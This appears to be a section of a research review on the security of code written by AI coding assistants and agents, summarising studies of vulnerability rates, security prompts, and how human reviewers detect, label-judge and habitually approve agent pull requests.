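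This test was strict because a single missing protection was enough to fail it. Most of the mistakes appeared in every program written without Copilot, so the trial could not have shown Copilot making them more common. Copilot doubled the number of working Gmail programs, but none of them were secure. A program that doesn't run is unlikely to reach customers, so an assistant can put more insecure code into use even if each program is no less secure.

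Few developers realized that their code was insecure. Asked whether they had solved the task securely, they disagreed for 8 of the 44 solutions written without Copilot and 3 of the 44 written with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and some of the eight may have been unfinished Gmail programs. Programming experience and previous use of the interface made people more likely to get the Gmail task working, but no background was enough to make the code secure. The study did not measure how much people trusted Copilot, but it did examine their prompts. Only two of the 44 people deliberately raised security, and both rated their security knowledge highly.

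### Agents in real projects

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of coding-agent sessions from public projects whose developers chose to install a logging tool called Entire. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, and about 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. Entire records which lines of each commit came from the agent and which from a person. People wrote all the committed code in 25% of sessions, agents wrote at least 99% of it in 41%, and the two shared the work in the rest.

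To estimate how often commits introduced vulnerabilities, Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, on each project before and after every commit. They counted the new warnings in files the commit had changed and divided that count by the number of added lines. Commits written almost wholly by an agent had 0.47 new warnings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for code that people and agents wrote together and 0.12 for code written only by people. The agent rate was about 3.8 times the human-only rate, but was still only one warning in roughly 2,100 added lines.

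This comparison does not prove that using an agent caused the extra warnings, because developers chose when to let an agent write everything. They may do so more often in new personal projects and write by hand in older ones with strict review. Baumann and colleagues adjusted their cost comparison for the type of request and project, but reported unadjusted security rates. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. Even in the human-only sessions, people had an agent to explain and debug code.

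Counting by lines can also mislead. The rate for all commits was 0.13, so the commits written almost wholly by agents must have supplied only a small share of the added lines, and most of the rest came from commits with a much lower rate. If some human-only commits included long files that a person had copied in or another program had generated, those files could have added thousands of lines but few warnings, making human code look safer than it was.

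Semgrep's warnings are also an imperfect measure of vulnerabilities. A third of them came from one rule about build settings, which warns when a project runs third-party code identified by a label that someone could later move to different code. That risk is real but has little to do with how well an agent writes a login page. If agents set up such builds more often than people do, this rule could explain part of the gap. Semgrep could also easily miss a password-reset link that works twice. Mousavi and colleagues had to inspect their Gmail programs by hand because no automated tool could detect the mistakes they were looking for.

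### Adding security requirements to the prompt

Agents seldom ask about requirements that a developer has left out. In SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested the effect of including security requirements in the prompt from the start. Claude Code and Codex each built 100 web applications twice, once from a description alone and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. The applications ranged from single-purpose tools to platforms with several user roles. The added paragraph was the same each time and told the agent to prevent SQL injection, store passwords safely and keep secrets out of the code, among other things. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, much newer models than those in the early trials.

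Andročec then ran several scanners on the code and the running applications. The paragraph reduced the number of findings per application by 35% (95% confidence interval 29–40%), from about 20 to between 13 and 14. The effect was similar for both agents. In the applications' own code, findings the scanners rated high severity fell from 103 to 54.

Fewer findings do not necessarily make an application safer. Much of the reduction came from problems that are easy to detect, such as missing security instructions to the browser, weak cookie settings and error messages that reveal too much. A total count gives each of these the same weight as an SQL injection. An application could have ten fewer such findings and still let one customer open another's orders. Andročec did not confirm that anyone could exploit any of the findings.

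The paragraph also led the agents to install more outside packages, an average of around six per application instead of three. High-severity warnings about known flaws in packages rose from 198 to 344, which more than offset the improvement in the applications' own code. The number of warnings per package did not rise, so the agents were installing more packages rather than worse ones. A known flaw may not matter if the application never uses the affected part, but somebody has to check that and keep the package up to date.

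Some of the extra packages had no obvious purpose. Among 38 pairs of JavaScript applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 36 included a login or session package when the prompt had the security paragraph, compared with 17 when it did not. The agents seem to have treated "configure secure session cookies" as a request for sessions. The number of warnings also varied with the choice of package. Of the JavaScript applications built with the paragraph, 67 used at least one of three packages that rely on a long chain of other software, and these averaged 5.1 high-severity warnings. Another 12 used only alternatives that do the same jobs without that chain, and had none. Andročec sensibly suggests naming the preferred packages in the prompt, but the agents chose the packages here and nobody has tested the instruction.

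The experiment cannot show whether the security wording made the difference, because the longer prompt also led the agents to build more and work longer. Claude Code's median time per application rose from 180 to 350 seconds. The estimated reduction in findings was smaller for the more complex applications, about 26–30% instead of around 40%. All the applications were new, so the agents were choosing every setting for the first time. Andročec expects less benefit in existing projects and cites SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests for such projects. Only 11.8% of the best agent's solutions were secure, and hints about the vulnerability did not help.

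### Choosing how to work with the agent

A developer who wants an agent to build a password reset feature can write down the security requirements first, do part of the work themselves, or inspect the code after the agent finishes. They can also combine these approaches.

Writing requirements first takes little effort and has experimental support, but the developer has to know what to ask for. Andročec's paragraph covers password storage but not reset links. For this feature, the developer would have to specify what a short request leaves open, for example that the link works only once. The prompt could also name the packages to use and tell the agent not to add others without asking.

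Having a person write some of the code makes sense if they know the subject well. In SWE-chat, shared work had nearly as low a rate of warnings as human-only work, which is encouraging, but the same doubts about cause apply. In the trials, however, when developers worked without AI, 40% of the freelancers' working submissions stored passwords unsafely, and none of the professionals wrote fully secure Java code. A developer who knows little about login security might do better to choose a well-tested library than to write the token code by hand, and could still control the requirements and tests.

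When developers let the agent finish first, they think about security during review rather than while writing, a change that developers have also described in interviews. Asking the AI to check its own work can help. Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 of their participants' Copilot sessions and asked Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices." It corrected 13 of 14 problems with the encryption version and 42% of the missing server-name checks. In the Gmail task, it neither fixed nor mentioned the missing random value, so a developer who relied on its review would not have learned of the problem.

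The developer also has to act on the advice. During the trial, one participant asked Copilot for a security review of the Gmail code, was advised to encrypt stored credentials, and finished without doing so. People in these trials often believed that insecure code was secure, so an impression that the code looks fine is a poor reason to stop checking. A developer who wrote "the link works once" before the agent started can test this at the end by resetting the password and then opening the same link again.

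## Looking for vulnerabilities in agent-written code

A developer who asked for a reset link that works only once knows to test it by opening it twice. A reviewer who doesn't know about that requirement has to work out what the code should do and what it should never allow, then think of inputs the author ignored and try them. Reading the changed lines is often not enough, because code can be vulnerable even when no single line looks wrong.

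### An invoice download that passes its tests

Suppose the web shop lets customers download their invoices. The browser sends a file name such as "invoice-1042.pdf," and the agent's code appends it to the path of the invoices folder, opens that file and sends it back. The agent has also written two tests, both of which pass. One requests an existing invoice and receives it, and the other requests a missing invoice and receives an error.

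The pull request's description says that customers can download their invoices. The reviewer has to add the unstated requirement that customers can download their own invoices and nothing else on the server. A useful question is then which file the server opens if the name contains "../", which means "go up one folder" in a file path. A request for "../settings/mail.txt" would leave the invoices folder and might return the mail server's password. This flaw is called path traversal, and the reviewer can confirm it by sending the request to a test copy of the shop.

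The same question helps in judging the repair. An agent might fix the problem by deleting "../" from the name, but an attacker could then send "....//", which becomes "../" once the code deletes the three characters in the middle. A safer repair works out the full path and refuses anything outside the folder. Even then, a customer could change the number in the file name and download somebody else's invoice. That flaw is a missing check rather than a faulty line of code, so the reviewer will find it only by remembering that customers should not see each other's invoices.

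### Weaknesses that recur in agents' pull requests

Reviewers can save time by knowing which flaws to expect. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 pull requests by five agents, all from before August 2025. The researchers found them by searching the AIDev dataset for security terms and using a language model to remove false matches. They then ran Semgrep on each project before and after the change and counted the new warnings. Although these pull requests dealt with security, 104 of them (15.4%) added at least one warning, for a total of 853. The table pairs each main type of warning with a question a reviewer could ask.

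| Weakness | New warnings | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient regular expression | 306 | How long does the pattern take on a long input that almost matches? |
| Command injection | 110 | Can a user's text become part of a command that the server runs? |
| Path traversal | 87 | Can a user name a file outside the permitted folder? |
| User-controlled format string | 69 | Does a user's text serve as the template for a message, rather than a value in it? |
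| Cross-site scripting | 60 | Does a page show a user's text without making it harmless first? |
| Password or key in the code | 48 | Would anyone who can read the code learn a secret? |
| SQL injection | 17 | Does the code paste a user's text into a database command? |

A regular expression is a pattern for matching text, for example to check the form of an email address. Some patterns take so long to process certain inputs that an attacker can tie up the server by sending such an input. Warnings about these patterns top the list, but 289 of the 306 came from 15 rejected pull requests by GitHub Copilot, the only rejected Copilot pull requests with any warnings. The same 15 produced 92 of the command injection warnings and 40 of those about secrets, so they account for most of the warnings in three of the seven rows.

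Path traversal was more widespread. It was among the most common weaknesses in merged pull requests by Copilot, Devin and Codex, and at least 57 of its 87 warnings were in merged code. It probably deserves more attention from reviewers than its third-place ranking suggests.

Project maintainers were about as likely to merge a pull request that added a warning as one that didn't. In Rabbi and colleagues' breakdown, about 14% of the merged pull requests (51 of 354) and 13% of the rejected ones (29 of 219) had added a warning. Maintainers may have overlooked these problems or correctly judged them harmless. The researchers did not establish which warnings pointed to flaws an attacker could exploit.

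Agents also make mistakes in the files that control how a project is built and run. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) examined such files in 4,022 agent pull requests from AIDev. The study used two language models to look for security smells, which are patterns that suggest a risk without proving that anyone can exploit it. The models flagged 38.9% of the pull requests. On a sample that people had labeled, about 91% of the models' flags were correct, and the models caught about 78% of the smells.

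Most of the smells (82%) concerned outside software, such as an installation command that doesn't pin the version. A reviewer can easily check for these by finding every place where the change downloads something and asking whether it will download the same thing next month.

Real passwords and keys were much rarer but more urgent. Sakib and colleagues confirmed 74, and people had introduced about two-thirds of them. A reviewer who concentrates on the agent's lines could miss a key that a colleague pasted in while testing. Only 14 of the 74 drew a warning during review, all from automated tools. The researchers count the other 60 as missed, but a chart on their poster labels them "silently removed," so somebody may have noticed some of them and removed them without comment.

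These figures don't show whether agents do worse than people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared agents' pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 with human ones from the same period. It searched the added lines of Python, JavaScript and TypeScript for text patterns that suggest eight types of weakness. At least one such pattern appeared in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Agents also wrote passwords and keys into the code less often (0.9% against 2.2%).

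People may have given agents simpler or safer tasks, and many of the agents' pull requests came from projects with no human pull requests in the sample. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, about twice the human rate, but its typical pull request was more than nine times as long. Searching for text patterns is also crude. An early version of Kraishan's search mistook ordinary import lines for path traversal and inflated that count about 150-fold.

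The three studies drew on the same dataset but reported rates of 2.9%, 15.4% and 38.9%, largely because they looked for different things in different files. None of these rates is the share of agent pull requests with a vulnerability. All three methods are also better at finding suspicious code than missing code. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test by DryRun Security in which three agents each built two applications. DryRun said that the agents often left out security components or made mistakes in login logic. The company sells security tools, so it has an interest in finding such problems, but a search for known patterns would easily miss them.

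### The silent-defect experiment

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people find mistakes in an agent's code when nothing signals a problem. All 36 participants could write basic Python. Six rated themselves as beginners, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. Each did six short tasks with a coding agent, such as adding up members' charges and refunds, and could consult the full requirements.

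The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks, failed the automatic checks in two others, and passed them despite a silent defect in the remaining two. When the code failed, a comment explained what was wrong. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The first three tasks included one of each kind of code. Participants then saw how their solutions had done before starting the other three, which also included one of each kind.

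Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result (39%). In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the required checks, but in 23 of these it was something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence of the defect. In five of those 35 cases they did not recognize what the evidence meant. They recognized the other 30 defects and fixed 26 of them, and they fixed two more defects in other ways.

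The charges task shows why general checks fail. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a canceled charge would reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect. In another task, the code was supposed to merge classes that overlapped in the same room, but it also merged classes held back to back. Only one of 12 fixed that. Few people think to test a class that ends at the exact minute the next begins. A file name containing "../" is similarly easy to overlook as a test, since customers would never type one by accident.

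Confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a similar result for 86 Python programmers who judged AI-written assertions, which are statements in the code about what should be true when it runs. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit.

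Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. In the silent-defect experiment, the 16 participants who fixed one defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they fixed. But they gave the ratings afterward, and finding a defect may itself make people feel they were thorough.

It is similarly unclear whether longer checking helped. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, but the 10.8 minutes include repairing the code and testing the repair. Requiring reviewers to spend ten minutes on each change would not necessarily produce the same result.

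A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but one of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. This fits the older research on complacency, but the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive. Over the whole experiment, participants were no better at finding silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

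Participants improved between rounds, fixing 28% of the silent defects in the first and 51% in the second. They made extra checks about as often in both rounds, but in the second they were better at recognizing a defect when they had evidence of it. Seeing their results may have helped. One participant, after failing a task that had seemed to go well, suspected "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Reviewers in a company seldom learn so quickly what they missed.

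More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The last figure is rough because there were only seven advanced programmers, but even they left more than four in ten defects unfixed. Experience with agents made no measurable difference, so someone who hands work to agents every day is not necessarily good at checking it.

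A team should not expect its own reviewers to find vulnerabilities at the same 39% rate. The defects were ordinary functional bugs that the researchers had planted, and success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Some participants said they put in less effort because nothing was at stake. On the other hand, the programs were short and the requirements were written down, whereas a reviewer of the invoice download would have to supply the most important requirement from their own knowledge.

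### Reviewers miss vulnerabilities in human code too

*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) notes that OWASP, a nonprofit software security foundation, considers security-focused code review probably the best way to find security bugs early. Experiments from before coding agents suggest that ordinary reviews are often much less effective at this.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' vacations, without mentioning security at first. Of these participants, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Eighty reviewed code with an SQL injection vulnerability, and 52 of them (65%) found it. The other 66 reviewed code that accepted a number without checking it, so a user could gain by entering a negative one, and only 14 (21%) found that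 flaw.

Both flaws occur because the code trusts whatever the user enters, and a simple check on the input would fix either. SQL injection, however, is a textbook example, and participants who found it often said it was common and easy to notice. To find the unchecked number, participants had to come up with the attack themselves, much as those in the silent-defect experiment had to come up with a revealing test.

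Braz and colleagues then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 found it on the second attempt, and many explained that they had needed a reminder to think about security. Only seven of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number then found it. In all, 60 of the 146 participants (41%) never found the vulnerability.

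Real projects give a similar impression. Braz and colleagues cite an analysis by di Biase and colleagues, who found that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned possible security flaws. That figure could be low because few changes had such flaws, but it suggests that reviewers discussed security little.

These results make it hard to blame AI for the misses in the silent-defect experiment. That experiment had no comparison group reviewing human code, and the tasks differ too much to compare its 39% with the 65% and 21% here. Agents could still make an old weakness more harmful by producing more code to review, and reviewers might read code differently when they know an agent wrote it.

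### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

If reviewers miss vulnerabilities partly because their attention is elsewhere, asking them to look for vulnerabilities might help. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested this with 150 people, who reviewed 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. It wrote the user's password to a log file in plain text after a database error, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

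The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One received no special instructions, and another was asked to focus on security. The other two got the same request plus a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general items, and the other's had seven items chosen to fit this code. Both checklists included items that pointed to the two flaws.

| Instructions | People | Found the logged password | Found the outdated method |
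|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The request greatly increased detection. Across the three groups that received it, about 46% of participants found the logged password and 62% found the outdated method, compared with 3% and 21% without it. Braz and colleagues describe participants who received the request as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. One person without the request explained having been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security."

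The researchers found no measurable benefit from the checklists. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, such as the seven-percentage-point higher detection of the outdated method with the tailored list. But the participants' explanations suggest why a list might not help much. Several who missed the outdated method said they lacked the knowledge to recognize it, and one had considered MD5 a good choice. A reminder to check that the code uses a strong method is of little use to someone who doesn't know which methods are strong. A few people also said they had read the list only after finishing the review, or had ignored it.

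Other participants found the list useful. Some had overlooked the log file until an item on the list reminded them to check it. A list may therefore still be a useful reminder for people who know the subject, as long as nobody treats a completed list as proof that the code is safe.

Asking reviewers to look for vulnerabilities takes almost no effort, but the experiment measured only a single review. Participants who heard that the researchers were interested in security could guess there was something to find. If the same reminder appeared at the top of every pull request, it might lose its effect, as permission prompts seem to. It would make sense to save it for security-relevant tasks, where reviewers have good reason to take it seriously.

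A more specific review request may help, because many of the misses in the silent-defect experiment came from people who checked the code without testing anything that could reveal the defect. For the invoice download, the developer could ask, "Which files can a customer reach with this?" and have the reviewer list the file requests they tried. A list that includes "../settings/mail.txt" and another customer's invoice number is much more informative about the review than "looks good." Neither experiment tested this kind of review request, and the reviewer still needs to know what "../" does.

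## How reviewers treat code they know an agent wrote

A reviewer checking the invoice download may know that an agent wrote it, for instance because the pull request appears under the agent's name. That knowledge could lead the reviewer to reject code they would have accepted from a colleague, or to approve a flaw they would have caught in a colleague's work. Agents and people submit different kinds of changes, so comparing their real pull requests can't easily separate the reviewer's attitude from the quality of the code. Several researchers have avoided this problem by showing people the same code under different labels.

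### The same code under different labels

In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to compare two repairs for each of four real vulnerabilities in Java programs, choose one and explain why. One vulnerability was a path traversal flaw, like the one in the invoice download. The researchers then told participants, falsely, that a person had written one repair and a language model the other, and let them choose again. In fact, GPT-4o had written one and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other. Both repairs passed the tests, and the researchers had checked by hand that they worked.

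The final analysis covers 372 choices by 79 students and the 14 professionals, excluding people who withheld consent or failed most of the attention checks. When participants were told that a language model had written the repair they preferred, they switched to the other one in 17.2% of cases, compared with 6.5% when they were told that a person had written it. The second figure is a useful baseline because some people change their minds whenever they get another look. The gap of almost 11 points could come from distrust of AI, respect for human authors or both. The study can't separate these explanations because all participants were told about authorship before they chose again.

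The gap came entirely from the students, who switched in 19.0% of cases under the AI label and 6.3% under the human one. The professionals switched in two of 28 cases under each label. Experience may make people less sensitive to the label, but 28 choices per label are too few to rule out a gap as large as the students'. Even the students usually kept their first choice. In 73% of the explanations they gave after hearing the label, participants did not comment on who had written the code.

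The professionals also mentioned security less often than the students did when explaining their first choices (27% of answers against 49%). Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken security for granted because they knew both repairs had passed the tests. That would be automation bias, which can mislead a reviewer whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a much larger group of professionals. In October and November 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the description said the author had used AI and whether it listed the author as junior or very senior. The AI label had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code's security, quality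 or readability, but they rated the same code as less secure when the listed author was junior.

The label in this experiment described a person who had used AI, not an agent working alone, and some engineers may have overlooked it. The researchers measured opinions of the code rather than whether engineers found the bugs planted in three of the four pieces. Equal ratings are evidence that the label didn't prejudice the engineers, but they don't show that the engineers checked either kind of code well enough.

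The engineers may have been so relaxed about AI because they were familiar with it. 98% of them used it to write code. Butler and colleagues cite a study by Gai and colleagues in which reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Nearly all of this difference came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves.

Reviewers describe themselves as more cautious than the Microsoft ratings suggest. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 65% said they initially trusted pull requests written mainly by AI less than those written by people. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Respondents also relied less on tests when reviewing AI-written changes. For these, 55% considered working through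 the critical cases themselves enough evidence to approve, compared with 29% for human-written changes. This kind of check reveals silent defects, provided the reviewer thinks of the right cases.

These answers describe intentions, and people may act differently when reviewing a real change. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labeled as human or AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Distrusting AI may not help a reviewer much when a change is hard to follow.

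### Where reviewers look

Eye tracking can test whether people who intend to be careful also read differently. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 practitioners who each reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code before AI coding tools became common, but in two of the files the researchers labelled sections as the work of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each of these sections was labelled for some participants and not for others.

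Participants spent longer looking at complex code when it had the AI label. For one 25-line section, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. It made little difference for short, simple sections. One participant, a game developer, said that strange code by a person probably has a reason, whereas strange code by an AI "immediately jumps out."

The label did not change how far participants' eyes jumped from one point to the next. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of close reading and long ones as a sign of skimming, so they conclude that people spent more time on labeled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. That conclusion depends heavily on one measure. A reviewer who stares at a condition while working out what happens when a value is missing may be checking it thoroughly. Scoring whether participants found the faults planted in the files could have helped test this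 conclusion, but the researchers did not do so.

Of the 32 participants, 20 said they applied the same standards to all the code, and the other 12 adjusted theirs to the mistakes they expected from AI. Those who trusted AI more focused on readability and style, while those who trusted it less looked for errors in logic. A reviewer focused on style might improve the variable names in the invoice download and miss the path traversal.

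Fourteen participants also used the prompt in their review, some to check that the code matched it. This is a sensible way to see whether the agent understood the task, but it would not help with the invoice download, because the request never mentioned the files that customers must not reach.

*How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022), an older comparison, found that programmers paid less attention to AI code. Participants wrote code with either an early version of GitHub Copilot or a human partner, while the researchers counted fixations, or moments when the eye rests on one point. The average count was 2.10 with Copilot, 2.38 when the participant was typing alongside a human partner, and 2.33 when the partner was typing. The difference is modest, and its cause is unclear because the code also differed. Participants were also writing a program rather than reviewing a finished change.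 People may slow down when their task is to judge labeled code, but pay less attention to AI suggestions while building something.

Knowing that AI wrote the code can also help people find its mistakes. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), 28 people looked for and repaired errors in AI-written code. Those who knew that AI wrote it searched more and repaired it better, but had a higher workload.

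Other labels can change how people read code without clearly changing what they decide. In *An Eye for Trust* (2026), Yabesi, Amini and colleagues gave 37 students six code changes to review, each marked as high or low priority and as the work of a senior or a junior developer. Students spent about 10% longer on high-priority changes, and the developer's stated rank affected which parts of the code they looked at. Neither label had a significant effect on how many changes they accepted. If labelling code as agent-written makes reviewers spend longer on it, their decisions may not improve.

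### Security pull requests in public projects

Siddiq and colleagues identified 1,293 security-related pull requests that agents made to real projects in the AIDev dataset. Maintainers merged 61.5% of those that had closed, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests and 79.2% of security pull requests by people. The researchers conclude that reviewers examine agents' security work especially strictly.

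The size of the changes could explain much of the difference between the agents' security work and their other work. The researchers measured size by counting the words in each pull request's description and divided the pull requests into three groups.

| Length of description | Security: closed | Security: merged | Other: closed | Other: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 125 | 86.4% | 10,175 | 84.6% |
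| 36–69 words | 153 | 86.3% | 11,220 | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 852 | 53.4% | 8,759 | 60.2% |
| All | 1,130 | 61.5% | 30,154 | 77.3% |

Maintainers merged 61.5% of security pull requests and 77.3% of others, a gap of 15.8 points. If they had merged security pull requests at the same rate as others of similar length, they would have merged 84.6% of the 125 short ones, 84.1% of the 153 medium ones and 60.2% of the 852 long ones, or about 747 of 1,130 (66.1%). The mix of lengths therefore accounts for about 11 points of the gap and leaves 4.6.

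The reverse calculation gives security pull requests the same mix of sizes as the rest but keeps their own merge rate at each size. Maintainers would then have merged 76.8% of them, half a point below the actual rate for other work. Size accounts for most of the gap in both calculations. The results differ because maintainers were stricter with security pull requests only when they were long, and long pull requests make up 75% of the security group but 29% of the other group.

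Size may explain some of the remaining difference, because the top group has no upper limit and that group's security pull requests could still be longer than its other ones. But description length is a rough measure of how much code changed, and it depends heavily on the agent. The typical security pull request by Codex had a 42-word description, compared with 336 words for GitHub Copilot and 421 for Claude Code.

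The groups in the table therefore partly reflect which agent wrote the code. Maintainers merged 87% of Codex's security pull requests but only half of Copilot's. Each agent's rate for other work was close to its security rate, at 86% for Codex and 56% for Copilot. If each agent's security work had been merged at the same rate as its other work, the overall merge rate for security would have been roughly 64%. This suggests that the mix of agents could account for about 13 points of the 15.8-point gap. The two adjustments overlap because Codex also wrote the short descriptions, so their effects can't be added together.

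Claude Code is the clearest exception. Maintainers merged 59% of its security pull requests and 74% of its others, although it submitted only 67 security pull requests.

The comparison with people needs the same caution. Among human pull requests, the gap in merge rates between security and other work was only 4.3 points, and Siddiq and colleagues argue that reviewers are therefore much harder on agents. But they did not adjust this comparison for size, and the human pull requests came from 198 projects, while the agents' security work came from 520. They also cite a smaller gap between agents and people, found by Watanabe and colleagues, in which maintainers of 157 projects accepted 84% of pull requests by Claude Code and 91% of human ones. Maintainers may also have had good reason to reject more of the agents' work, but nobody checked here whether the rejected code was sound.

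Time to close is better evidence of extra caution, because a difference remained among pull requests of similar size. Long security pull requests took a median of 16.5 hours to close, compared with 5.7 hours for other long ones. Short and medium ones closed within minutes whether or not they concerned security.

The security pull requests that added new features, such as a login method, took a median of almost ten hours, while those that changed security settings or compliance files took less than one. Settings changes are often small, but one wrong access setting can expose as much data as a faulty login function.

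### Pull requests that close within minutes

Half of the agents' pull requests outside security closed within 0.11 hours, or just under seven minutes. A developer can read a small change in that time, but a second person can rarely notice the pull request, understand it and comment. These pull requests averaged 0.8 formal review actions, such as an approval or a request for changes, so some must have had none.

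The seven-minute median mostly reflects how people used Codex, which submitted about two-thirds of these pull requests. The median for Codex was roughly a minute, while the medians for the other agents ranged from 53 minutes for Cursor to almost 13 hours for Copilot. A few projects also had a large influence, with one supplying more than a quarter of the dataset's pull requests.

Developers start Codex themselves, so they can inspect its work before they open a pull request. The time a pull request takes to close doesn't include that inspection, so a fast merge doesn't prove that nobody read the code. But if the only person who read it is the one who requested the change, the code has had no independent review. Duma and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), found that many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that people who do take part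 often guide the agent instead of independently reviewing its code.

Codex's security pull requests closed almost as quickly, with a median of about four minutes. Many were probably small, and four minutes may be plenty for a simple library update. But even a one-line change can be dangerous, such as replacing the secure random generator in the password-reset feature with an ordinary one. The pull requests that closed within minutes may not have been reviewed at all, in which case the question of whether reviewers were too harsh or too lenient doesn't apply.

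### Reviewers who keep seeing agents' work

Reviewers may also review differently as they gain experience with agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people in the AIDev dataset who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months, most of them in 2025. A GitHub review can approve a change, ask for changes or just comment, and one pull request can receive several reviews.

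The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. The share that approved the change rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. Comparing the first tenth of reviews with the last gives a larger rise, from 27.9% to 42.4%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

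Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation for the rise in approvals. After many harmless changes, reviewers may have begun to inspect new ones less before approving them. Approvals could also have risen because the agents improved, reviewers had good reason to trust them more, or reviewers had too much to do.

#### Better agents

The agents' makers updated their products during 2025, so later changes may have deserved more approvals. If better agents were the main cause of the rise in approvals, approval should have tracked the date. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each reviewer and found that the number of reviews a person had already done predicted approval better than the date did.

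This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a person's review count always rises with the date. The median reviewer had only 17 reviews, too few to separate their effects reliably. The typical pull request did not get smaller over the period, which makes it less likely that agents simply submitted easier changes, though size does not measure quality.

#### Justified trust

Reviewers may have learned which mistakes an agent tends to make and stopped looking for the others. Such calibrated trust could save time without letting more flaws through. Yu and colleagues doubt that it is the full explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers with calibrated trust would approve more but inspect as closely as before.

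The number of comments, however, depends on the number of flaws in the code as well as on the reviewer's effort. For example, a reviewer might check 100 changes in each period and comment on every flaw they find.

| | Flawed changes | Flaws caught | Changes approved | Flaws approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reviews | 20 | 15 | 85 | 5 |
| Later, with a better agent | 8 | 6 | 94 | 2 |
| Later, with a less careful reviewer | 20 | 6 | 94 | 14 |

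In both later cases, approvals rise from 85 to 94 and comments fall from 15 to six, but the careful reviewer lets two flaws through and the careless one lets through 14. We would therefore expect more approvals and fewer comments whether the reviewer is careful or careless. A reviewer with calibrated trust can also inspect less, as long as they cut back where the agent is reliable.

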